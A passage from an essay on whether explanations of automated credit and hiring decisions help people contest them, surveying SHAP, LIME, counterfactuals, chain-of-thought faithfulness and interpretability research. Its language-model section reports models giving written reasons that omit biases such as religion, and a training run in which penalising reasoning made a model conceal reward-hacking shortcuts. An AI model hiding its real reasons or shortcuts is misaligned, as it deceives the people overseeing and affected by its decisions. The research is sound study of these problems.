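The proof for SHAP and trees relies on the fact that, apart from the overall average score, the woman's shares depend only on files that have at least one value in common with hers. If facts such as income can take any value on a continuous scale, the chance is zero that any of 1,000 other applicants drawn at random matches her exactly on any fact. A deep enough tree can therefore put each of them in a compartment so small that it contains no file with any of her values. Someone could then change those 1,000 scores in any way, and keep the overall average the same by adjusting the scores of other people who also have no values in common with her. Her shares would still be −0.125 and −0.075, so they are compatible with any scores for the 1,000.

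Explaining more decisions doesn't help, because most of the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations. A model can match each explanation in a tiny region of inputs and behave in any way elsewhere. (For anchors, the proof requires that the rules not overlap.) The results hold even if nobody cheats and the explanations are calculated correctly.

The result for additive models is surprising because SHAP recovers each fact's contribution to such a model exactly. The woman would learn how far her income had moved her score from the average. But if the income curve could jump anywhere, she would learn nothing about what her score would be with an income 10 higher. The lender could solve this by printing the whole curve, as it can with the additive models that Rudin recommends.

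These theorems assume facts that vary continuously, so they rule out less than they may seem to. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for models that are constant within each cell of a fixed grid. A model with 20 yes-or-no facts is in effect one of these, provided that every combination of facts can occur. When some combinations never occur, SHAP can fail again, because it depends on how the model scores them.

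The negative results also concern what a recipient can rule out with certainty. Training rarely produces a model that treats 1,000 people in 1,000 unrelated ways, so a recipient might still learn from an explanation that some behaviour is much more likely. Günther and colleagues leave arguments from probability, and the question of how much information people need, to future work.

Their positive results guarantee little by themselves. A tree three questions deep has at most eight end points, and so at most eight different scores. Once two of those scores belong to the woman and her counterfactual, the tree can give at most six others, compared with seven without the counterfactual. The explanation counts as informative because it rules out some patterns of seven different scores, but that would hardly interest her. The theorem also covers trees 30 questions deep, which can have over a billion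 end points. Günther and colleagues therefore treat informativeness as necessary for a useful explanation, but not sufficient.

### Tests on specific questions

People often use attributions to judge whether a higher value of some fact would raise or lower a person's score, and whether the model responds to that fact at all near that person's file. An earlier paper, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), examines both questions for methods that are *complete*, meaning that the shares add up to the gap between the score and the average, and *linear*, meaning that in a model without interactions each fact gets the share it would have on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a baseline file to the actual one.

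They proved that no test based only on such attributions can beat guessing for every model in a moderately rich class:

share of "no" cases correctly identified ≤ 1 − share of "yes" cases correctly identified.

These are guaranteed minimums over all the models in the class. If a test is guaranteed to recognise at least 80 per cent of the models in which a higher income helps, the highest minimum it can guarantee for models in which a higher income hurts is 20 per cent, and a biased coin could match both guarantees. The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the woman's file but differ elsewhere by just enough that both give her the same attribution.

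This can easily happen with an ordinary rule. On Taylor's old scorecard, applicants lost nine points after six months at an address. Someone who moved in five months ago would get 39 points for time at her address, and if the average applicant got 33, her SHAP value for it would be +6. She might conclude that time at her address was helping her, even though waiting two more months would lower her score.

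The theorem is about worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained neural networks. They used five sets of tabular data, including one on credit approval, and three sets of images. For each set they trained ten networks, took 20 cases, varied the features by up to 10 per cent of their range, and checked whether the attributions predicted what the networks did. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain slopes did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did well on images. These experiments are stronger evidence against SHAP than the theorem is, because nobody had designed the networks to defeat it.

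They also proved that slopes are reliable for small enough changes. But the results of Günther and colleagues show that without a limit on how fast the slope changes, "small enough" could mean a change of a single cent.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. In one of their examples, the question is whether a model responds to any of ten features. If the model's output cannot change too fast, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a response more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false positives. An analyst could use the same method to test whether a higher income would help the woman.

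Even a correct explanation would describe the model, not the applicant's finances. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that attributions are causal only under assumptions that people rarely state and that hold even less often. For example, if the applicant raises her income by taking a second job, other facts in her file may also change, such as her time with her main employer.

### When explanations disagree

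Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly worked with explanations. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a refused loan where, according to one explanation, a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal, while according to another it made refusal less likely. When the researchers showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists, in 86 per cent of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

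Recent work on credit finds the same problem. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them differently. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. LIME's explanations also vary between runs because it alters copies of the case at random. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that they varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's for the same case. A lender that must give its main reasons for a refusal could therefore give different ones depending on which program it used and, with LIME, on which run.

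*XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement between explanation methods as evidence. On one set of credit records, the methods agreed about the length of the loan, the amount and the lack of a checking account, so those patterns deserve more trust. They agreed less about age, and even two programs for estimating SHAP values differed. Comparing methods is sensible practice for an analyst, but agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods all summarise the same model in related ways. If two explanations are each compatible with any behaviour elsewhere, their agreement doesn't rule any of it out.

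Explanations sometimes disagree because the models they describe work differently. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared attributions in 93,510 cases and found that models of different types, such as trees and linear models, often rely on different features even when their predictions are equivalent. Each attribution could be right about its own model. A lender that chooses a tree because it is slightly more accurate is therefore also choosing the reasons applicants will be given, usually without meaning to.

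### Biased models with harmless explanations

A lender can use this freedom to hide factors in its decision. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes studies in which a provider could often choose a valid counterfactual that left out sensitive features. Suppose any one of lower debts, a higher income or a different postcode would have got the woman the loan. If the postcode stood in for race, the lender could hide that by truthfully mentioning only her debts.

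In other experiments, researchers built models that discriminated on real data while their LIME and SHAP explanations looked unbiased. Both methods rely partly on artificial records that don't resemble those of real people, so a model can treat those records fairly and still discriminate against real people. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model reasons fairly, even when nobody is trying to deceive.

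The experiments show what a determined provider could do, but not how many lenders do it. They matter most where the lender runs the program and the applicant cannot access the model. An auditor who can submit real files and compare the scores does not have to rely on the lender's explanation.

### The "bait and switch" objection

Babic and Cohen (2023) argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* that post-hoc explanations are the wrong kind of thing to satisfy a demand for reasons, because they are produced after the fact and are neither unique nor sincere.

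The explanations are not unique, so people cannot plan around them. If one program attributes the decision to the woman's debts and another to her house moves, she doesn't know which to change. The explanations are also not sincere, so they may leave out the actual reasons for the decision. Babic and Cohen call them "insincere-by-design" and compare them to fool's gold. Finally, they cannot justify blame or praise, because they are produced after the decision. If a loan officer refuses a man because of his religion and later cites his income, people blame the officer for the real reason, whether or not income would have been a good one.

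Leonelli (2026) goes further in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, describing such explanations as the work of a separate mechanism with no formal connection to the original model. This is too strong as a general claim, because the SHAP shares and the closest counterfactual in the loan example are both mathematical functions of the model. The problem Günther and colleagues identify is that, although the model determines the explanation, many very different models could have led to the same one.

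The charge of insincerity also fits some methods better than others. It fits LIME fairly well, since LIME replaces the lender's model with a simpler one and reports that model's coefficients. A lender that offers a counterfactual, such as that debts 2,000 lower would have produced a score of 0.50, is being honest unless it presents this as *the* reason for its decision, because a counterfactual is not a claim about what caused the model's output.

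Babic and Cohen prefer interpretable models, though they accept that these will sometimes be less accurate. They think institutions should openly choose between interpretability and accuracy when the two conflict, and stop pretending that explanations remove the need to choose. Judging by the evidence on tabular data, a lender might lose little accuracy by using an interpretable model, but a hospital that reads scans could lose much more.

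### Finding faults in a model

An explanation that doesn't fully reveal how a model works can still help developers find its faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it classified 94 per cent of the test messages correctly. LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions, showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the messages' headers. That word appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. On web pages collected elsewhere, the program was right only 57.3 per cent of the time. A version trained without many of the misleading words did worse on the original test (88.6 per cent) but better on the web pages (69.0 per cent). Most of the non-experts who saw the explanations chose this second version, even though the original test scores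 favoured the first.

The well-known classifier that used snow to distinguish wolves from huskies came from a similar experiment. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained it badly, on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed 10 of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

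These results are compatible with the impossibility theorems because a developer can treat an explanation as a hypothesis to test. If LIME highlights "Posting", the developer can delete the word, train the program again and see whether it improves. If the explanation was misleading, the developer has lost an afternoon. The woman can't run this test, and she could spend a year paying off a debt that didn't affect the decision. Mittelstadt and colleagues make a similar distinction by comparing these explanations to Newtonian physics. Engineers use it safely because they know where it becomes inaccurate, but it can mislead someone who doesn't know its limits. Günther and colleagues accept that even uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data and fixing code.

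The evidence from fault-finding is weaker than it seems, however, because in both examples the researchers already knew what the fault was. *Feature salience* (2026) also argues that attributions depend on how much a feature stands out, not on how useful it is for the task. It discusses a famous case in which an attribution method highlighted a photographer's watermark in images given to a classifier of cars and horses, and researchers found that the watermark was associated with one of the two classes. If the method tends to highlight watermarks whether or not the model uses them, this result is poor evidence that the model depends on the watermark, though many people took it as proof that such methods reveal what a model has learned. To check, the developer still has to remove the watermark and run the model again.

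### Adding a guarantee about the model

A lender can make an explanation more informative by adding a fact about the model as a whole. Suppose it tells a rejected applicant that she would have scored 0.56, above the 0.50 needed for approval, if her debts had been 3,000 lower. If it also guarantees that changing anyone's debts by up to 1,000 never moves their score by more than 0.06, she can work out that paying off any amount between 2,000 and 4,000 would bring her score to at least 0.50, provided nothing else in her file changed. Without the guarantee, she would know only the result of paying off exactly 3,000, and the lender might still refuse her if she paid off 3,100.

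Other guarantees work in the same way. An anchor with no exceptions covers everyone who meets its conditions, whereas a rule with 95 per cent precision may be wrong about any one of them. If the lender has proved that no change smaller than the one it described would have got an applicant the loan, she knows that the model refuses every file that differs from hers by less than that.

Somebody has to verify the guarantee. That is easy with 20 yes-or-no facts, but the results of Barceló and colleagues suggest it can take far too long for a large neural network. A lender may do better to build the limit into the model from the start, for example by restricting how fast its score can change. The woman also has to know about the limit. Otherwise she can learn only about a single point from a counterfactual, while an engineer who knows that the score changes slowly can learn more from it.

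Günther and colleagues suspect that useful explanations are available for every case only if the model is already simple. If so, post-hoc explanations are no substitute for restricting the model. But a model can be simple in the sense that its scores change smoothly and still be unreadable. A network with a million adjustable numbers may change its scores slowly enough for the woman to rely on the range from 2,000 to 4,000, even though nobody could follow how it reached 0.40.

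## Can language models give the real reasons for their decisions?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, seem to be an exception to the argument. They are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, so nobody can follow their calculations. But if an employer gives one a résumé and asks whether to interview the candidate, it can write a paragraph about the candidate's experience before it answers yes or no. A lender could do the same with the woman's file and send her the paragraph, which would give her reasons in ordinary language about her own case.

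Computer scientists call this text a *chain of thought*. Unlike the explanations from LIME and SHAP, it comes before the decision. Each word becomes part of the input the model uses to compute the next, so the text can affect the decision. But the model also has the whole file as input when it decides, and a fact in the file can influence the decision without appearing in the text.

Written reasons are *faithful* if they are the reasons that produced the output. They can be sensible and correct about the applicant without being faithful, just as people in the choice-blindness experiments gave sensible reasons for choices they had not made.

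### Changing one fact and reading the text

To test whether a model's written reasons are faithful, researchers make two versions of a file that differ in one fact and run the model on both. If the decisions differ and neither explanation cites that fact, the explanations have probably left out something that affected the decision. A single pair is weak evidence, because a language model can give different answers to the same file, so researchers repeat the test on many files.

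Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, set two conditions for what they call an unverbalized bias:

1. The fact shifts decisions in one direction. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which the model approves only the first version, and *c* the number in which it approves only the second. If the fact made no systematic difference, *b* and *c* would be about equal. McNemar's test uses (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), which is large when the decisions flip mostly one way.
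2. The text seldom cites the fact as a reason. They set the limit at 30 per cent of the pairs that flipped.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 acted as a loan officer and assessed two versions of an application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model approved one and rejected the other. Its explanation for the rejection was that the ratio of debt to income was an insurmountable concern, but in the approval, the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the two versions led to different decisions.

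A gap of 3.7 points is about 92 extra approvals. The reported significance level implies that the decision flipped in about 350 pairs, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. This imbalance is strong evidence that religion influenced the model's decisions overall, but much weaker evidence about any one applicant, because many of the flips may have been chance. To find out whether religion affected the woman's own refusal, someone would have to run both versions of her file many times.

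The test also does not show that the stated reasons were irrelevant. The debt ratio probably did affect the decisions. A supervisor who read either explanation alone could even accept it as a justification. The supervisor could see that the debt ratio had not determined the outcome only by comparing the two explanations, since the same ratio appeared in both an approval and a refusal.

### Race and gender in hiring

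In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took real résumés from information technology workers and changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. They asked language models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

With short prompts, these instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The gaps rose to as much as 12 percentage points. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity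 language on one company's careers page was causing the gaps, but the gaps remained about as large after they removed it.

Asking for reasons sometimes helped. When GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only yes or no, the company description produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. When the models had to write their reasoning first, the researchers found no measurable gap. But the gap returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10 per cent, so an employer could not rely on written reasoning to prevent it.

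The researchers then used keywords and a second language model to search the written reasoning for race and gender in the conditions where the gaps were statistically significant, and found no mention of either. They also examined the reasoning that Claude 4 Sonnet had learned to produce through further training, in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. Changing the name changed the decision for 63 résumés, but race and gender did not appear as factors in the reasoning for any of them.

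Removing names might not solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni technology network to anonymous résumés. The models they tested favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse over those from Georgetown and Emory. Colleges also differ in prestige, so this result alone does not prove that the models were responding to race.

The size of the gaps depends heavily on the set-up. Karvonen and Marks mention a large study by An and colleagues. It included job descriptions and locations, and found gaps of only 1 to 2 per cent. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on Karvonen and Marks's résumés and mostly found gaps of 3 to 5 points. The models in these studies all date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for the ones employers use now. Still, the results show that an employer could read every explanation its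 model wrote and miss a gap of 10 points.

### What moves a loan decision

Arcuschin and colleagues did not choose in advance which biases to look for. They showed a language model 30 of the 2,500 artificial loan applications and asked it to suggest facts that might influence a decision. It then wrote paired versions of the applications for each suggestion, and the researchers used a stricter significance threshold to allow for the number of suggestions they tested. They found these effects on loan approvals, none of which the models usually cited as a reason:

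| Applicants approved more often | Models affected, out of seven | Size of the gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Those with better English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Those who wrote more formally | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Members of minority religions | 1 | 3.7 |

Arcuschin and colleagues leave it to users of their method to judge whether these effects are unfair. Few people would defend basing loan decisions on religion. A lender might argue that applicants who write carefully are more likely to repay, but it would need evidence, and it could not make that argument until it knew that its model favored formal prose.

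Citing a fact is also a low standard of honesty. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote about applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models. For one concept related to race, it did so in 67.5 per cent of ordinary responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. But in loan cases, it often added that the information was irrelevant to the decision. The researchers count such a dismissal as citing the fact, so their method would not report an unverbalized bias even if the fact influenced the decision. The table therefore leaves out a worse kind of unfaithful explanation, in which the model names the real influence but denies that it mattered.

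Training a model to reason at length did not seem to help. QwQ-32B, which has had such training, showed as many unverbalized biases in loan decisions as a related model without it, though the biases differed.

### Penalties that reach the written reasoning

A lender that saw its model mention an applicant's religion in its written reasoning might be tempted to train the model to stop mentioning religion. An accident at Google suggests what could go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of scoring well without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem.

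According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. If those signs are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading, such words stayed about as common throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in the first run.

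This small run did not contribute to any released model or involve decisions about people, but the same thing could easily happen with such decisions. If training penalises a model for writing "Hindu" in its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by leaving out the word, whether or not religion still affects the decision. If religion does still affect it, the lender would be less likely to find out, because the explanations would no longer mention it. Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

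Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems, where a model must work through steps to reach an answer. Screening a résumé does not require this, so a model can reach its decision another way and still write a plausible account. Even on hard problems, this holds only if the model cannot do the work without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what models do.

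### Tracing the calculation inside a network

If the text is unreliable, researchers can examine the calculation itself. This work, called *mechanistic interpretability*, aims to find out which parts of a network represent which ideas and how those parts combine to produce an output.

An early obstacle was that a single value inside a network, known as a neuron, often seemed to respond to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Knowing that it was active therefore told researchers little. One solution is to train a second network to translate the first one's internal values into *features*, each of which ideally stands for one idea. nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, explains how to use features to trace a behaviour in GPT-2, a small and old language model. In outline:

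1. Train substitutes for the parts of the network. Each substitute tries to reproduce what its part does, but uses only a few features at a time.
2. Run the network on a prompt with the substitutes in place and record which features are active.
3. Work backwards from the output to find which features contributed to it, and which earlier features contributed to those.

The result is a *circuit*. For a loan decision, it might show that a feature for Hinduism strengthened a feature for community ties, which in turn made approval more likely. The applicant would then learn about an influence that the model's written explanation had left out.

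But the circuit belongs to the substitutes, which only approximate the original network. The circuit is therefore another post-hoc explanation, and may be wrong about the decision it is meant to explain. To check it, researchers have to change the relevant values in the original network and see whether the decision changes as the circuit predicts.

Tracing also often fails. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported that their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful examples captured only a small part of what the model was doing. That figure does not come from decisions about people, but a lender with a similar success rate could not use tracing to explain the decision to about three out of four rejected applicants.

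Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had hoped for something like a highly accurate MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), the company's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now works more on problems where it can help within about 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so the team wants tools that inspect internal values directly. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

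These were decisions about where to spend effort, and neither team had shown that full understanding is impossible. One researcher, Cammarata, has become more optimistic, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence and that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of adjustable numbers. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data.

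Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, it removes one obstacle to tracing, but understanding each neuron is still not the same as understanding a decision, just as reading each question in a large ensemble of trees is not.

### Removing one influence

Correcting a single bias may not require understanding the whole model. Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the influence of race and gender from four openly available models without tracing any circuits.

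At each layer, a network represents what it is reading as long lists of numbers. The researchers ran each model on artificial prompts about Black and white people and averaged the numbers for each group. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction *u* that corresponds to race. For any list of numbers *v*, the product *v*·*u* gives its position along that direction. The researchers then moved every list to the midpoint *m* between the groups:

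new *v* = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *m*)*u*.

Suppose the average position is 3 for prompts about Black people and 1 for prompts about white people, so that *m* is 2. A résumé at 2.7 and one at 0.8 would both move to 2. Their positions in directions at right angles to *u*, which may carry information about the candidate's experience, would stay the same. The researchers made this correction at every layer and for every piece of text the model read, and did the same for gender.

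The correction worked much better than instructions. Realistic details had raised the racial gap in one model, Mistral Small 24B, from 2 points to 11, and the correction brought it close to zero. Across all the tests, the remaining gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The correction also greatly reduced the effect of the alumni networks, even though the researchers had found the direction using prompts that contained no such clues. This is their best evidence that the models had been inferring race from the colleges.

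The correction had only small side effects on most of the models. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points, and in settings where there had been little bias, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. The method may be less dependable elsewhere. Karvonen and Marks report that when Nguyen and Tan tried a related technique on two smaller models, it removed only about half the bias and worked poorly when the wording of the prompts changed. Karvonen and Marks did not apply their correction to the commercial models whose written reasoning they had checked. An employer that rents such a model usually cannot edit its internal values and would have to rely on the company that made it to apply the correction.

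Other researchers have also succeeded with simple methods. A speaker in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* recalled a case in which more elaborate techniques had been useless, but subtracting a model's internal values on one prompt from its values on another worked. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved way to read the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. With a tool like this, an auditor might notice that a lender's model represents an applicant's religion while processing her file. That would be a reason to investigate, but a model can represent a fact without using it, so the auditor would still have to change the fact and see whether the decisions changed.

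People can therefore find an unfair influence without understanding the whole model. Arcuschin and colleagues found the effect of religion on loans without looking inside the model, and Karvonen and Marks reduced the effect of race by changing one direction among thousands. This weakens the argument that unfairness must stay hidden in a model too complex to understand. However, a lender still cannot promise that its model has no unfair influences, because each test covers one influence under particular conditions. The models in the hiring study, for example, passed the tests with short prompts but failed when the prompts described a real company.

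Completely understanding the model would help most in finding influences that nobody has thought to test. Automated suggestions of what to test can partly replace that understanding, as they did with formal writing. To see how much their method misses, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour or disfavour applicants on 20 different grounds and not to mention this in its reasoning. The method detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases, but the researchers knew which grounds to test, and a lender looking for real biases would not.

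## What helps a person recognise and overturn a wrong decision?

Even an accurate explanation protects a rejected applicant only if she can use it to recognise that the refusal was wrong and get it reversed. Many experiments instead measure whether people feel that a decision was fair. People may accept a mistake if someone explains it considerately, or resent a correct decision that comes without an explanation.

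### Explanations and the feeling of fairness

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of an AI system. Some read how the system worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 on a seven-point scale without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 for those who read how the system worked, and 4.33 for those who read how it had reached its recommendation. How respected participants felt accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust.

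The reported results do not separate right rulings from wrong ones, so the drop in intended appeals could be good or bad. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and half of each group appeals. If reviewers reverse every wrong refusal they see, 50 people get their loans. If a considerate letter then reduces appeals to 40 per cent in both groups, the lender handles 100 fewer appeals and ten more wrong refusals stand. A letter that helped people recognise mistakes would reduce appeals among the 900 who were rightly refused and increase them among the 100 who were not.

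People's sense of fairness also depends heavily on whether they got what they wanted. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) reports a randomised online survey in which getting a good outcome raised people's ratings of an algorithm's fairness more than being told it was strongly biased against certain groups lowered them. Ratings can still partly reflect how a model treats different groups. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) describes two sub-experiments in which a model treated two groups either equally or unequally. Unequal treatment had no reliable effect on fairness ratings in one sub-experiment. In the other, ratings averaged 19.37 under the fair model and 17.26 in one of the groups under the unfair model, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

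The style of an explanation seems to matter mainly when people can compare several. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, showed 325 people in the United Kingdom 12 invented cases in which a computer had decided against somebody, for example by refusing a loan or a promotion. There were five groups of 65. One group saw no explanations, and each of the others saw a single style throughout:

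- how much each fact had counted for or against the person
- what change would have altered the result
- a similar past case
- statistics about people of the same age, sex or occupation

Ratings mostly did not differ significantly between the four styles of explanation. For loans, style accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in how fair people thought the process was. When another 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same person, the figure was about 8 per cent. Explanations that compared the person with a past customer were rated worst, especially against those that named a change that would alter the decision. The reported tests appear to compare the four styles with each other, so they provide little evidence about whether any explanation is better than none.

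Binns and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that participants who said they understood how a decision was made were more likely to say that the person deserved it, with a correlation of 0.36. But understanding a decision can also mean seeing that its basis was bad. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), a small pilot with 58 participants in three conditions, similarly found that people who knew more about AI gave higher fairness ratings to both the information they got and the process itself. The condition accounted for about 28 per cent of the variation in ratings of the information and 11 per cent in ratings of the process.

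### Do people notice a model's mistakes?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people correct it. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple linear model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two facts about an apartment or all eight. The predictions were the same for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

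People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. In the first experiment they also said they were more confident in the model, but they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box.

To test whether people noticed mistakes, the researchers included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who could not. Judging from the test statistics, the difference was roughly 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and a little over a third of a standard deviation in the second and fourth.

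The third experiment, in which participants gave their own estimates for every apartment before they saw the model, found no such difference. The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment's oddness, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that the apartment's combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Participants who saw the warning corrected the model more, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

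A lender could apply both findings by having its officers read each file before they see the score and having software flag unusual files. But these participants were members of the public, not loan officers, and the mistake was an absurd price. Discrimination is harder for an officer to spot, because each file may look normal on its own.

The study also offers evidence for readable models. The researchers knew which apartments the model would get wrong because they had read its formula and noticed how much it added for bathrooms. They acknowledge that this would have been harder with a black box. A readable formula can therefore help someone looking for faults in a model, even if it distracts someone working through cases one by one.

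### Advice for next time and grounds for reversal

If the woman is told that she would have got the loan with debts 2,000 lower, she has *recourse*, meaning steps she can take to get a different decision in future. Recourse assumes that the present decision was correct. If the refusal was a mistake, she would be spending 2,000 to make up for the lender's error.

*Contestability* means being able to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed. Huang and Grote note that recourse assumes cooperation, since the applicant takes both the decision and the advice on how to change it at face value. Someone who contests a decision assumes the opposite, and the lender may prefer that she not find the mistake.

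The two aims also require different facts, so a single counterfactual is unlikely to serve both. Advice is useful only if it concerns something the applicant can change, such as her debts, whereas a complaint of discrimination usually concerns something she cannot easily change, such as her race or age.

How much evidence a person needs depends on whether she wants the decision reviewed or reversed. Huang and Grote say her evidence must meet a *triggering standard* to start a review and an *overturn standard* to reverse the decision. For a decision to count as contestable, they require only that she can meet the triggering standard. Evidence of a serious possibility of error meets that standard, even if nobody yet knows whether there was an error.

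### What makes a refusal wrong

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what such evidence must prove. It distinguishes the lender's actual decision from two decisions that might have been right. Let *y* be 1 if the woman would repay and 0 if she would not. Let *p*(*x*) be the true share of people with her characteristics *x* who repay, which nobody knows exactly. The lender has only its model *f* and the file, which may contain mistakes.

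| Decision | How to reach it | When it would be approval |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | Look at what would really happen | She would repay (*y* = 1) |
| Epistemically correct | Compare the true probability with the threshold | *p*(*x*) is above 0.50 |
| Actual | Compare the model's estimate with the threshold | *f*(the file) is above 0.50 |

"Epistemically" here means relative to the facts that the lender takes into account. If 58 per cent of people with the woman's characteristics repay, the lender made an epistemic mistake when it refused her, because that rate meets its own threshold. If only 45 per cent repay but she would have been one of them, the refusal was epistemically correct but normatively wrong. A lender that decides by probabilities accepts some mistakes of this second kind.

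Freiesleben and colleagues use these distinctions to set out four levels of contestability, from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest:

| Level | What has gone wrong | What can support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would repay | Relevant facts that the lender left out |
| Epistemic contestability | The lender refused someone whose true probability is above the threshold | Wrong data, or conflicting predictions from equally good models |
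| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about some file close to hers | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a correct intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model gives a wrong probability for some file close to hers | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a correct intuition |

The lower two levels are so weak because almost every model makes mistakes somewhere. If the data are accurate, an epistemic mistake about the woman implies a wrong decision nearby, since her own file counts as nearby. But a wrong decision nearby may be about someone else, so it does not establish an epistemic mistake about her.

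### Why a strange explanation is not enough

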